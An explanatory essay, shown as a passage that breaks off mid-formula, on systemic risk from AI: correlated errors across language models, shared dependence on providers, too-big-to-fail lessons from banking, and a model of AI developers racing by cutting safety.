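Language models from separate suppliers can still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of models on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement of a connection between the two,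 so a customer who bought both for safety would have had no public warning that the second added little protection.

Random guessing is a weak baseline for judging shared error, because even unrelated models would choose some of the same tempting wrong answers. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) estimated how tempting each wrong answer was from the behaviour of the models outside the pair being compared. They tested 38 models, which form 703 pairs, on ten benchmarks and scored shared error from 0, meaning no more than chance would produce, to a maximum of 1. They treated two models as more diverse the less a compression program could shorten their combined answers to unrelated prompts. Shared error fell by about half, from 0.167 among the least diverse pairs to 0.086 among the most diverse, but remained above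 chance. Differences in the meaning of the answers did not predict shared error, with scores of 0.141 and 0.139 at the two ends of that measure.

Companies also use models to judge the output of other models, and agreement between judges is supposed to count as evidence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that, on one set of comparisons, errors had a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini. The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and a model with openly available weights. An open-weight judge therefore adds more independent evidence than a leading model from another provider, though this did not always make the majority vote more accurate. On a second dataset, judges from the GPT, Claude and Grok families still shared more errors than open-weight judges did, but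 Gemini judges shared only slightly more.

The consequences are easiest to see when several models vote on an answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of 15 models scored only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven medical AI systems on difficult patient cases. A majority of the systems chose the same wrong option on 9 of its 11 multiple-choice cases. Because these cases were few and deliberately hard, the result is weak evidence of how often such systems fail together in routine care.

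Software engineers have studied this problem for decades because they once hoped that separate teams writing the same program would make independent mistakes. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programmers independently wrote the same missile-launch program, and their programs failed together more often than expected by chance. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. Out of a million random inputs, 429 caused two or more of the 48 programs to fail, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. Many of the errors came from hard or ambiguous passages in the specification, so the agents' shared dependence on that document explains part of why their programs failed together.

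Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three, and about two-thirds of all possible groups of three never failed. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 models on 224 programming problems, voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. This was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have brought. When all the programs came from one model, the share was below 30%. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the instructions.

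Researchers seriously dispute how to read this evidence. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, but adjusted for the difficulty of each question. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. Models may look alike because they all fail on hard questions. But an analyst has to estimate difficulty from the models' own failures. When Jo and colleagues used only OpenAI's models, which probably share designs and training data, the method found almost no monoculture because it attributed every shared failure to a hard question. The similarity reappeared once they added models from other companies. Monoculture is therefore harder to detect when the models being compared are more alike. Faulty tests are another problem. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that on some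 questions that all or nearly all of 37 models missed, the models agreed because the test was wrong.

This dispute matters less for systemic risk than it seems to. If every available model misreads the same kind of contract, all their users are exposed, whether the cause is shared training data or a difficult contract. The cause does matter for the remedy, because switching suppliers won't help if the contract is hard for every model. A larger gap in the evidence is that none of these studies measures how often many users meet the same question at about the same time. The studies count shared errors on fixed lists of questions, but a shared error becomes a simultaneous loss only when users' questions coincide in this way.

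### A faulty update

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to software that organisations had bought to protect each of their computers. The update crashed millions of Windows computers around the world, and technicians had to repair each one by hand. Each computer crashed because it had received the same file, not because another computer had infected it, so an airline and a hospital with no connection to each other lost their systems on the same morning. Cutting links between organisations would not have prevented the crashes, and a customer of another security firm was safe from the fault even if it did business with both the airline and the hospital.

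Cecchetti and colleagues, whose report dates the outage to 2025, use it to illustrate dependence on a service with few substitutes. It is at least as good an example of common exposure. Other security products were on the market, but nobody could install one in time to help.

Their report also includes a matrix that marks which of eleven existing features of AI contribute to each of the five sources of financial fragility. Only the difficulty of monitoring AI contributes to all five, but model uniformity and the concentration of providers each contribute to four. Institutions that use similar models end up with similar exposures and react to news in similar ways, which makes leverage more dangerous, and the discovery that a popular model is faulty could start a run. A handful of providers would become hubs linked to many institutions and would be expensive to replace. The matrix records the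 committee's judgement about which connections exist but does not estimate their strength, so uniformity is not necessarily more dangerous than a feature with fewer marks.

The problem is also older than AI. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that risk managers learn the same theory from the same textbooks, and that four suppliers have more than half the market for financial risk-management software.

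### Whether a few good models are safer than many poor ones

A few well-tested models may fail less often than many poor ones. The formula from Nagaraj and Lee helps to compare two fleets. In the first, every agent runs on the same model, which has a 0.2% chance of a shared fault that costs each agent 100. The second uses very many separate models, each with an independent 1% chance of the same loss. The first fleet has a lower expected loss per agent, 0.2 compared with 1, but a higher expected shortfall, 8 compared with about 1. As with the two banks, the better choice depends on how much worse it is when everyone loses at once.

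In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026), the second of whom co-wrote the 2021 paper that began the debate, argue that most objections to monoculture in hiring fail. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten go without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. The next firm may still hire an applicant whom the first rejected, because it chooses from those who remain, and that applicant may now rank highest. A single algorithm may also make discrimination easier to find, since anyone can trace the outcome to one ranking. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) supports part of this argument by bounding the welfare loss in one kind of hiring market, where monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk.

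This weakens some of the evidence about exclusion. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants at random. Some of the applicants without interviews were surely poor matches for the job. Hedden and Raghavan also respond to such findings by arguing that an interview does little for someone who doesn't get a job.

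They do accept the argument from lost information. If the single algorithm is no better than each of those it replaces, a variety of algorithms makes better decisions overall. They propose combining the varied algorithms into one system that every firm uses, which can do at least as well as the variety did, though they are unsure whether that is practical. The Colombian results suggest one difficulty, since a simple majority vote among models that share errors can do worse than the best of them. AI services face another difficulty, because a combined system with one operator still has one update channel and one set of servers, so it can fail as CrowdStrike's product did, however varied its models are.

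The case for monoculture is strongest where errors only change who receives a benefit. Hiring is an example, because the number of jobs is fixed and someone else gets the job when an algorithm wrongly rejects one person. The case is weakest where errors destroy something, such as when a fault shuts down payment systems at twenty banks and nobody gains what the customers lose.

The example above makes the diverse fleet look better than it is, because real models from different companies do not fail independently. This correlation strengthens the case for using one excellent model on questions of judgement. It strengthens that case much less when the concern is outages and faulty updates, because separate companies have separate infrastructure unless they rent it from the same cloud provider.

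### Why everyone ends up with the same supplier

Under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, a risk is structural if the danger would not have been much lower had one actor behaved differently. The CrowdStrike fault was an accident rather than a structural risk, since one company could have prevented it with better checks before release. The dependence that turned one faulty file into a worldwide outage was structural. If a single airline had chosen another product, that airline would have kept flying, but every other customer's computers would still have crashed.

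The hiring example shows how such a dependence can arise from sensible choices. If both firms rely on their own assessments, each has a 22% chance of hiring the unsuitable applicant. If only one firm switches to the algorithm, its chance falls to 16%. Once both have switched, each has a 22.5% chance, slightly worse than at the start, but a firm that went back to its own assessment would have a 23.5% chance. The best combined result comes when only one firm uses the algorithm, but the other firm can then lower its own risk by adopting it too.

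Cost also concentrates the market for AI models. In a shorter policy note on their findings, Cecchetti and colleagues say that developing a new large language model is prohibitively expensive, which keeps competitors out, and that customers face costs when they change provider. They also mention network effects, where a product becomes more useful as more people use it. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, trace the supply chain to the heavy processing that generative AI requires. Major cloud providers supply ready-made models, and other organisations build them into their own products. A bank that buys fraud detection from one firm and customer service from another may therefore depend on the same model for both.

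The AAA ratings were widely used because of similar incentives. Hsu notes that the broad category was convenient for the banks that sold the securities, the investors who bought them, risk managers and regulators. An investor who distrusted the category could avoid some losses but could hardly change how everyone else classified their holdings.

Common exposure is structural when people's incentives keep recreating it. A warning may make some firms change if a dozen of them share a supplier by coincidence, but most will stay if the supplier is cheaper, better and hard to leave. They have one more reason to stay if they know that a government would probably not let the supplier collapse. More competition between suppliers would help with outages. It might do less about shared errors, because Kim and colleagues found that the most accurate models had the most errors in common, whoever made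 them, and customers want accurate models.

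## When an institution is too big to fail

An institution is too big to fail when its collapse would do so much damage that people expect the state to rescue it. The International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2014) prefers "too important to fail" because a bank's failure might cause havoc not only through its size but also through its connections, its complexity and a lack of substitutes for its services. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Governmental Rescues of "Too-Big-to-Fail" Financial Institutions* (2010), a staff draft for the official US inquiry into the 2008 crisis, gives similar reasons. A bank may be a leading firm in an important market, its default may bring down the firms it owes money to, or its failure may make people doubt other banks with similar loans.

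Contagion and common exposure explain why a government steps in. When lenders and banks expect it to do so, they behave differently long before any institution fails, and this creates a separate danger.

### How an expected rescue changes behaviour

Lenders normally watch a bank's risks because they may not get their money back. They charge more as the risk rises, or stop lending. Lenders who expect a rescue have less reason to do either, so the bank can borrow cheaply. According to the IMF, such a bank tends to take on more debt and riskier business. It may also grow larger than efficiency alone would justify, because a larger bank's failure would do more damage, which makes a rescue harder to refuse.

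A hypothetical bank owes 500 billion euros and has a 1% chance of failing in any year. Without a rescue, its lenders would lose half their money in a failure, so they expect to lose 0.5% a year and charge 0.5 percentage points more than they would on a safe loan. If they become certain of a rescue, they drop the surcharge and the bank saves 2.5 billion euros a year.

Now suppose the bank takes on riskier business that doubles its chance of failing to 2%. Unprotected lenders would charge another 0.5 percentage points, so the new business would have to earn at least 2.5 billion more a year to be worthwhile, but protected lenders would charge nothing extra. The bank's owners keep the extra profit in good years, and the public covers most of the loss in a bad one.

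A government could prevent this by convincing lenders that it will never rescue the bank. But the IMF acknowledges that a rescue may well be the best choice for the public once the bank is about to fail, and lenders know this too.

### Continental Illinois

Continental Illinois, a Chicago bank, grew from $21 billion in assets in 1976 to $45 billion in 1981. Illinois law did not let it open branches across the state, so it relied on other banks, foreign depositors and large domestic depositors for funding. By 1984 deposit insurance covered only $3 billion of its more than $30 billion in deposits. It had also bought $1 billion of energy loans from Penn Square, a small Oklahoma bank with reckless lending standards. Federal Reserve History's *Continental Illinois* recounts that a Continental employee warned in a memo that credit problems in those loans might be going unnoticed. Penn Square failed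 in 1982.

A run on Continental began around 7 May 1984, mostly by electronic transfer, and the bank lost about 30% of its funding in ten days. On 17 May the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits, guaranteed all of Continental's creditors, insured or not, and lent the bank $2 billion. Withdrawals resumed that summer, and the FDIC took an 80% stake in the parent company. Shareholders lost their investment, the managers lost their jobs, and the FDIC lost about $1.1 billion.

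Regulators acted because at least 180 other banks had substantial exposures to Continental, and because they feared runs on other large banks with similar bad loans. Later studies of bank share prices found mixed and generally weak evidence that investors expected such contagion. Regulators may therefore have overestimated the danger, but they had to decide within days. At a congressional hearing that autumn, a senior bank regulator admitted that the authorities had no way to manage the failure of the country's largest banks. Congressman Stewart McKinney replied that there was now a new kind of bank, one "too big to fail", and the phrase entered common use.

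Continental shows why governments find rescues hard to refuse, but it is weaker evidence that an expected rescue caused the bank's reckless growth. Its creditors had some reason to expect one, because regulators had already protected the uninsured creditors of two other fast-growing banks, Franklin National in 1974 and First Pennsylvania in 1980. Yet Continental's creditors ran, which they would not have done if they had been sure of a rescue. The guarantee probably had more effect on lenders to other large banks, who learned from it to expect similar protection.

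### Lehman Brothers and AIG

Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. The next day the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, announced that it would lend up to $85 billion to American International Group (AIG), an insurer with about $1 trillion of assets. According to the Federal Reserve's *American International Group (AIG), Maiden Lane II and III*, AIG's failure might have hurt state and local governments that had lent it money, retirement plans that had bought its insurance, and banks with large exposures to it. A default would also have disrupted the market for short-term corporate borrowing.

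The Federal Reserve's Ben Bernanke later said that AIG's failure would have intensified the general run on international banks, according to Fortune's *Why the Fed saved AIG and not Lehman* (2010). Cecchetti and colleagues add that even the firms that had contracts with AIG could not see most of its exposures. When AIG got into difficulty, those firms rushed to close their positions.

The loan's terms were harsh for AIG's shareholders. The interest rate began at 8.5 percentage points above a market benchmark, and the US Treasury became the beneficiary of a 79.9% stake in the company. AIG's creditors did much better, because the loan let the company pay its debts as they fell due. A rescue can therefore punish shareholders and still lead lenders to expect that they will be repaid.

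Lehman's creditors got no such help, and the contrast lets researchers test whether investors had expected rescues. In *The End of Market Discipline?*, Acharya, Anginer and Warburton (2022) measured the extra interest investors demanded on US companies' unsecured bonds. After Lehman collapsed, this premium rose more for large financial firms than for small ones. It had fallen more for the large firms after the government rescued another investment bank, Bear Stearns, earlier that year. Both changes would be expected if investors had been counting on rescues for large firms. The results held when the researchers used companies outside finance for comparison, so size alone is unlikely to explain them.

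The disruption that followed Lehman's failure seemed to confirm that such failures were intolerable, so letting Lehman fail did not make later refusals to rescue an institution more believable. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's staff concluded that regulators' actions in the following months showed they were determined to let no other important institution fail during the crisis. Some of the rescues also made large banks larger. With direct or indirect government support, JPMorgan Chase bought Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual, and Wells Fargo bought Wachovia.

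### How large the subsidy is

Nobody can observe what a protected bank would pay without protection, so researchers have to estimate it. The IMF's estimates are below. The first column of figures covers each region's most important banks, and the second covers only those on the global list of systemically important banks.

| Region | Borrowing advantage in 2013, percentage points | Implied subsidy in 2011–12, $ billion |
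|---|---|---|
| United States | at least 0.15 | 15–70 |
| Japan | 0.25–0.60 | 25–110 |
| United Kingdom | 0.20–0.60 | 20–110 |
| Euro area | 0.60–0.90 | up to 90–300 |

Some people in the industry think such figures are exaggerated, since large banks may borrow more cheaply because they are more diversified and efficient. Acharya and colleagues avoided much of this problem by measuring how much a firm's borrowing costs rose with its risk, instead of how low those costs were. From 1990 to 2011, borrowing costs rose less with risk for the largest financial firms than for small financial firms or large companies in other industries. From 2012, after the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, the researchers found no significant difference.

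Other evidence suggests that the expectation of a rescue has weakened but not disappeared. The American Economic Association's *Still too big to fail?* (2025) describes a study by Antje Berndt, Darrell Duffie and Yichao Zhu of six large US banks. Before the 2008 crisis, market prices implied about a 5% chance that the government would let such a bank's creditors take losses if it became insolvent. The implied chance rose to about 10% after the crisis and eventually to as much as 20%.

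In the example above, a 5% chance of no rescue would cut the lenders' surcharge from 0.5 to 0.025 percentage points. A 20% chance would cut it to 0.1 points. With the 20% chance, lenders would respond to risk four times as strongly as before the crisis, but only a fifth as strongly as they would if there were no prospect of rescue. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that large financial firms' borrowing costs now respond to risk as much as anyone else's. The remaining difference may be too small for that test to detect, or one of the methods may be misleading.

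A third method uses the returns that shareholders require. In Liberty Street Economics' *Did Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms Work Globally?* (2020), Asani Sarkar of the New York Fed reports that systemically important banks' advantage over other large banks rose from 1.57 percentage points a year before the crisis to 2.37, then fell to 1.37 after reforms began in 2011. He cautions that much else changed in the same years, so the reforms may not have caused the fall. In a separate comparison with large non-financial companies, the advantage fell in Europe and the United States but not in Asia.

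The Financial Stability Board (2021), an international body that coordinates financial regulators, evaluated reforms that made these banks hold more funds to absorb losses, tightened their supervision and prepared for their orderly failure. It found that the reforms had made banks more resilient and easier to wind down, with net benefits to society. It also found gaps, including incomplete rules for handling failing banks and too little public information about how those rules would work. It acknowledges that its evidence is indirect, because few banks have gone through the new procedures. Banks withstood the pandemic, but they did so with unprecedented public support, so their survival does not establish whether the reforms work.

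*Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis*, a set of comments on the 2020 draft of the evaluation, argues that the Board viewed banks' own funds too narrowly. Besides making bankruptcy less likely, ample own funds reduce a bank's need to shrink after a loss, which protects borrowers and other banks. Rescues of creditors have also continued. In 2023 the FDIC again covered some uninsured depositors after withdrawals helped to close several banks.

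### Whether an AI developer's failure would hurt lenders and markets

People who call an AI company too big to fail may mean that its collapse would damage lenders and markets, that its users could not replace its services quickly, or that the government would not let a national champion slow down. Each claim needs its own evidence, since a company that customers could easily replace could still owe so much money that its collapse would damage lenders and markets.

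The financial claim drew wide attention in November 2025. On 5 November, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested that the US government could "backstop" the company's investment in data centres. Wheeler (2025), in *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure*, quotes her as describing a guarantee "that allows the financing to happen". Friar retracted the remark that evening and wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure commitments.

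Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the next day that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, as Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn't Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025) reported. He added that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions or lose in the market. In a post reproduced in Dataconomy's *Altman rejects idea of federal bailout after CFO floats backstop proposal* (2025), David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout. He wrote that the country had at least five major developers of advanced models, and that others would replace any that failed. Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) quoted unnamed officials who also ruled out a bailout.

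In a letter of 18 November, which the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published, Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out that OpenAI had asked the administration for tax credits, loans and other help. She said the requests included loan guarantees or grants that could support its data centres, which is at odds with Altman's statement. She suggested that OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the government and the wider economy until the government had no choice but to pay. OpenAI's requests for support do not prove that this was its motive.

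Both kinds of support in dispute make borrowing cheaper, but they work differently. A government that guarantees a loan in advance can set conditions, charge a fee and record the possible cost. A rescue that everyone expects but nobody has promised comes with no conditions until the company is already failing. Only the expected rescue is the mechanism that economists have studied in banks.

Official denials are weak evidence against that mechanism. Before 2008, according to the IMF, governments practised "constructive ambiguity" about rescues, and investors still accepted lower returns on large banks' bonds. Borrowing costs would be better evidence. If lenders charged an AI developer less than an equally risky company with no political importance, and the gap widened after signs of government support, that would suggest they expected a rescue. The estimates described above cover only banks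 and other financial firms, so they cannot show whether lenders treat AI developers this way.

The damage a company's failure would do depends on who financed it. Suppose a company's value falls from $100 billion to $20 billion. If shareholders provided all the money, they lose $80 billion, and there are no lenders who could rush to withdraw their money. If the company owes $90 billion, its lenders lose $70 billion, and some of them may fail too. Cecchetti and colleagues list the high valuations of AI providers as a risk because they could lead to a sharp market correction. Warren stressed the debt, writing that OpenAI had lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025, more than three dollars for every dollar it made, and that tens of billions of dollars of debt backed its investments. These figures show that OpenAI needed a great deal of outside money at the time, but not that its lenders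 were too weak to absorb a loss.

Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, rejects the comparison with banks altogether, arguing that failure is a normal part of the technology industry. This argument and Sacks's remark about other developers are fair if one company fails for its own reasons, but neither addresses a single event that could hit all five developers. If investors lost faith in one company's plans, they might reassess the others, as depositors do with similar banks.

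The financial claim therefore describes a possible systemic risk, though so far there is better evidence of the developers' need for capital than of the damage their failure would do. A company could reduce most of the danger from its debts by borrowing less, so by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test that danger is not mainly structural. It would also become structural if lenders began to expect rescues for the whole industry, because a cautious company would then have to compete with rivals that could borrow cheaply for risky plans.

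### Whether users could replace a failed service

The operational claim concerns what Cecchetti and colleagues call a lack of substitutability. Thousands of companies use AI models from a very small number of providers, and by one estimate ChatGPT has more than 60% of generative AI subscriptions. A customer might need to switch suddenly after a software fault or a ransomware attack. A court could also force a provider to withdraw a model, for example over its training data.

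The number of providers is a poor guide to how quickly they could replace one another. If five providers each handled a fifth of all requests and ran at 90% of capacity, and one went down, the other four could absorb only about 44% of its work. They could build more data centres within a few years, which might be soon enough to keep the market competitive but would not help a hospital that needs the service that afternoon. Sacks may be right that other companies would take a failed developer's place, but its users could still face serious disruption in the meantime.

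Besides finding spare capacity, a customer switching AI models must connect its systems to the new model and check that it does the job. Market shares don't show how long this takes. Measuring how long customers took to switch after outages or model withdrawals would give much better evidence. CrowdStrike's customers had no time to switch, but an AI model may be easier or harder to replace than CrowdStrike's security software.

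Some customers limit their own dependence on a dominant AI provider. Cecchetti and colleagues note that financial institutions may adopt AI more slowly because they fear losing control or having to pay whatever such a provider demands. Models with openly available weights, which a customer can run on its own computers, also reduce dependence on one company, but their use can escape oversight and create exposures that regulators don't know about.

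An AI model can keep running through its developer's bankruptcy as long as someone pays for electricity, computers and staff, whereas a bank depends from hour to hour on its depositors' confidence. With preparation, the government could therefore keep an essential service available while the developer's shareholders and lenders took their losses. Conversely, a profitable developer can suffer an outage that no amount of money would fix in time.

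The operational claim involves both systemic and structural risk. An outage is a systemic risk when many essential services depend on the same provider, and it could reach finance from another sector. Cecchetti and colleagues give the example of an AI failure in an energy grid or telephone network that stops digital payments. The services' dependence on one provider is structural, as it was for CrowdStrike's customers. That dependence might also make regulators reluctant to order a flawed model out of service, even if its developer were small enough to be allowed to fail, because the order itself would cause an outage.

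### Whether a government would let a national champion slow down

The strategic claim is that a government values a company's progress so highly, for economic or military reasons, that it will support the company and resist anything that holds it back, whether or not the company is failing. Friar suggested something like this when, according to Storyboard18, she said that the US government saw AI as a national strategic asset. In her later clarification, which Wheeler quotes, she wrote that American strength in technology required the private sector and government each to play their part.

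Statements by a company that wants support are poor evidence of what a government would do. Sacks's post is more informative, since he spoke for the administration. He rejected a bailout but said the government wanted to make permitting and electricity generation easier. That suggests a commitment to the industry but not to any one company.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are a closer precedent for this claim than Continental or AIG, because they were private companies encouraged to grow for a public purpose until the government could hardly let them fail. The US government had sponsored them to support home lending. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's staff wrote that favourable treatment by Congress, lenders and rating agencies let them operate with less capital and cheaper funding than even the largest banks. They grew rapidly, and by 2003 they financed almost half of the home loan market.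 In September 2008 regulators took control of both companies and then gave them extensive support.

The precedent supports only part of the claim. Fannie and Freddie show how political favour can lead to cheap borrowing and excessive size. They don't show that a government would stop an AI developer from delaying a model over safety concerns, or weaken safety rules to keep the developer ahead. Evidence for that would have to come from government decisions in which speed and safety conflicted, such as an official's decision to press a company to release a model its own staff wanted to hold back.

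If the claim is true, the risk is structural. A government that wants the industry to move fast can support a rival when one developer slows down, so that developer's caution would do little to reduce the danger. Sacks's argument implies that the easier a company is to replace, the weaker the case for rescuing it, but an awkward consequence is that the company's own restraint can also achieve less.

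## Why competing firms create more risk than anyone wants

A firm that sees a danger may still add to it, because holding back alone costs the firm money and may do little to reduce the danger. Charles Prince, the chief executive of Citigroup, described this position to the *Financial Times* in July 2007, weeks before credit markets began to seize up. Speaking about loans for company buyouts, he said he expected trouble when easy credit ended, but that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance". He later told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that no single bank could credibly have backed away from such lending.

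A chief executive has an obvious reason to blame competition. Citigroup's largest losses came from mortgage-linked securities it had kept. JPMorgan Chase faced much the same competition but had kept far fewer of them, which suggests that banks could still be cautious even though competition made caution expensive. Economists have worked out more precisely when a bank has a reason to take risks that leave everyone worse off.

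### The damage a bank doesn't pay for

*Measuring Systemic Risk* (Acharya, Pedersen and colleagues, 2010) models the externality of bank failure. A bank's owners decide how much of their own money to put in and which assets to buy, and limited liability means they can lose only what they put in. In the model, a crisis occurs when the combined capital of all banks falls below a set fraction of their total assets. One bank's losses harm the wider economy only below that threshold, where each further euro of missing capital does a fixed amount of damage because banks sell assets cheaply and lend less.

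Suppose the banks need 80 billion euros of capital between them. In a bad year, which has a 5% chance, they would have only 75 billion, and each missing euro costs the economy 3 euros. If one bank raised another billion, the damage in a bad year would fall from 15 billion to 12 billion, an expected benefit of 150 million a year. If the extra capital costs the bank's owners 50 million a year, the public would want them to raise it. But the owners would pay the whole 50 million and receive almost none of the benefit.

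A bank can lose its capital harmlessly when other banks have plenty, so its own riskiness is a poor guide to the damage it may do. Acharya and colleagues measured how each firm's shares performed on the market's worst 5% of days. Together with the firm's leverage, this helped predict which large financial firms would do worst in the crisis of 2007 to 2009. The volatility of a firm's shares explained little of how it did.

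In the example, one bank could prevent the crisis by raising 5 billion, so by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test the danger isn't purely structural. The incentive behind it is closer to being structural, because every bank has the same reason to let another bank raise the money.

### Why banks choose to fail together

Expecting a rescue encourages a very large bank to take risks. Small banks can also hope for a rescue if enough of them fail at once, a problem that Acharya and Yorulmazer call "too many to fail" in a Bank of England working paper. Surviving banks can buy the failed ones when there are only a few, but when many fail, the regulator finds it best to rescue some or all of them. This gives banks a reason to make the same investments as each other, which is a collective form of moral hazard.

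In a hypothetical example, two banks each have a 10% chance of failing. A bank's owners get 10 if it survives and nothing if it fails alone. If only one bank survives, its owners gain another 2 by buying the failed bank cheaply. If both fail, the state rescues them and each bank's owners keep 4. Each bank's owners can expect 9.22 on average if the banks' investments are unrelated and 9.4 if they are identical, so they choose identical ones. Each bank is as likely to fail as before, but the chance that both fail rises from 1% to 10%. Without a rescue, the owners could expect 9 from identical investments and 9.18 from unrelated ones, so they would choose unrelated ones.

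The two banks in the earlier example of shared exposure became alike because each wanted to be safer. Here, banks become alike only for the prospect of being rescued if they fail together. Acharya and Yorulmazer found that this incentive is stronger for small banks, whereas the "too big to fail" problem mainly affects large ones.

Emmanuel Farhi and Jean Tirole reached a related result in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch and Systemic Bailouts*. A central bank can help struggling banks by cutting interest rates, but it can't limit the cut to particular banks. Much of the harm from a cut doesn't depend on how many banks need it, while the benefit grows with the amount of short-term debt they owe. The central bank therefore has little choice but to cut rates when every bank has funded long-term loans with short-term debt. A bank that refuses to take this risk earns a lower return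 for its shareholders than its rivals do, which is roughly what Prince complained about.

Farhi and Tirole mention commercial banks that, before the crisis, promised to support separate investment vehicles. These vehicles had almost no money of their own and borrowed for less than a month at a time on average. But the banks were also exploiting a loophole in capital rules, so they may have mainly wanted to hold less capital and given little thought to a joint rescue.

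### When sensible reactions cause the crash

Banks can also cause a crisis when they expect no help. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) uses a distinction between exogenous and endogenous risk that Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin proposed in 2002. Exogenous risk is what analysts estimate from past prices, as if market participants had no influence on it. Endogenous risk arises from participants' reactions to one another.

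Danielsson and Shin illustrated endogenous risk with London's Millennium Bridge, which swayed so badly at its opening in June 2000 that it closed two days later. A slight sideways movement made people adjust their steps to keep their balance. Because they adjusted at the same moment, they pushed the bridge further, and everyone had to adjust again. A thousand people walking independently would almost never fall into step by chance, but the bridge's movement gave them all the same reason to do so.

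Falling prices can do the same to banks. Suppose every bank has assets of 100, funded by 90 of debt and 10 of its own money, and a rule limits its assets to ten times its own money. Prices fall by 2%. Each bank now has 8 of its own money and must cut its assets from 98 to 80. One bank could sell 18 without affecting the price, but when all of them sell, prices fall by, say, another 3%. That leaves each bank with 5.6 of its own money, so it must cut its assets again, to 56. The original fall cost each bank 2, and the banks' own selling has already cost each of them another 2.4.

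A bank that ignored the rule and kept its assets would still suffer from the lower price. Endogenous risk therefore passes Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test more clearly than the externality does, and it is the closest of the finance results to structural risk.

Systemic risk is hard to predict from past data. Danielsson and Uthemann cite a database in which a typical OECD country has a systemic crisis in only one year out of 43, and add that every crisis is unique in its details. They also expect AI systems that trade with one another to face much the same problems as people, including runs in which each tries to get out first, even if every system acts rationally.

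### Racing to build AI

AI companies compete for more than ordinary profits, because the first to build a much more capable system may gain a large and lasting advantage. Competition can lead to shortcuts even when the rewards are smaller, as when Uber's engineers switched off the emergency brake in its self-driving car before the 2018 crash. Zwetsloot and Dafoe concluded that hiring more or better engineers might have helped, but that reducing the risk also required changing the pressures on them.

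The US National Transportation Safety Board put more weight on ordinary failings. In 2019 it named the probable cause as the inattention of the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, and it also criticised Uber's safety procedures. Other companies were testing self-driving cars in the same market, and none of their cars had killed a pedestrian. Competition probably made the shortcut tempting, but poor management better explains why Uber in particular took it.

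*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far such pressure could go. Several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing. If the AI works safely, the winner gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

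Suppose there are two teams, A and B, with μ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. The table compares full safety with safety cut to 0.75.

| | B keeps full safety | B cuts safety to 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps full safety | A expects 0.50, B expects 0.50; no disaster | A expects 0.28, B expects 0.54; 18% chance of disaster |
| A cuts safety to 0.75 | A expects 0.54, B expects 0.28; 18% chance of disaster | Each expects 0.375; 25% chance of disaster |

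If only one team makes the cut, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 72%, which more than compensates for the added risk. Of these two options, cutting is better whatever the other team does. Both teams therefore cut, and both end up worse off than if neither had, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same dilemma among AI companies, in which they all spend less on safety than they would like and still keep about the same positions in the race.

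If the teams can choose any level of safety, they go further. Against a fully safe rival, a team does best at about 0.82. The rival's best reply is about 0.70, the reply to that is about 0.62, and the process continues until both teams reach 0.5. There, a small further cut of ε would raise a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. But the team already wins one time in n, where n is the number of teams, and the cut would make each of those wins riskier by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

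s = μ / (e × n),

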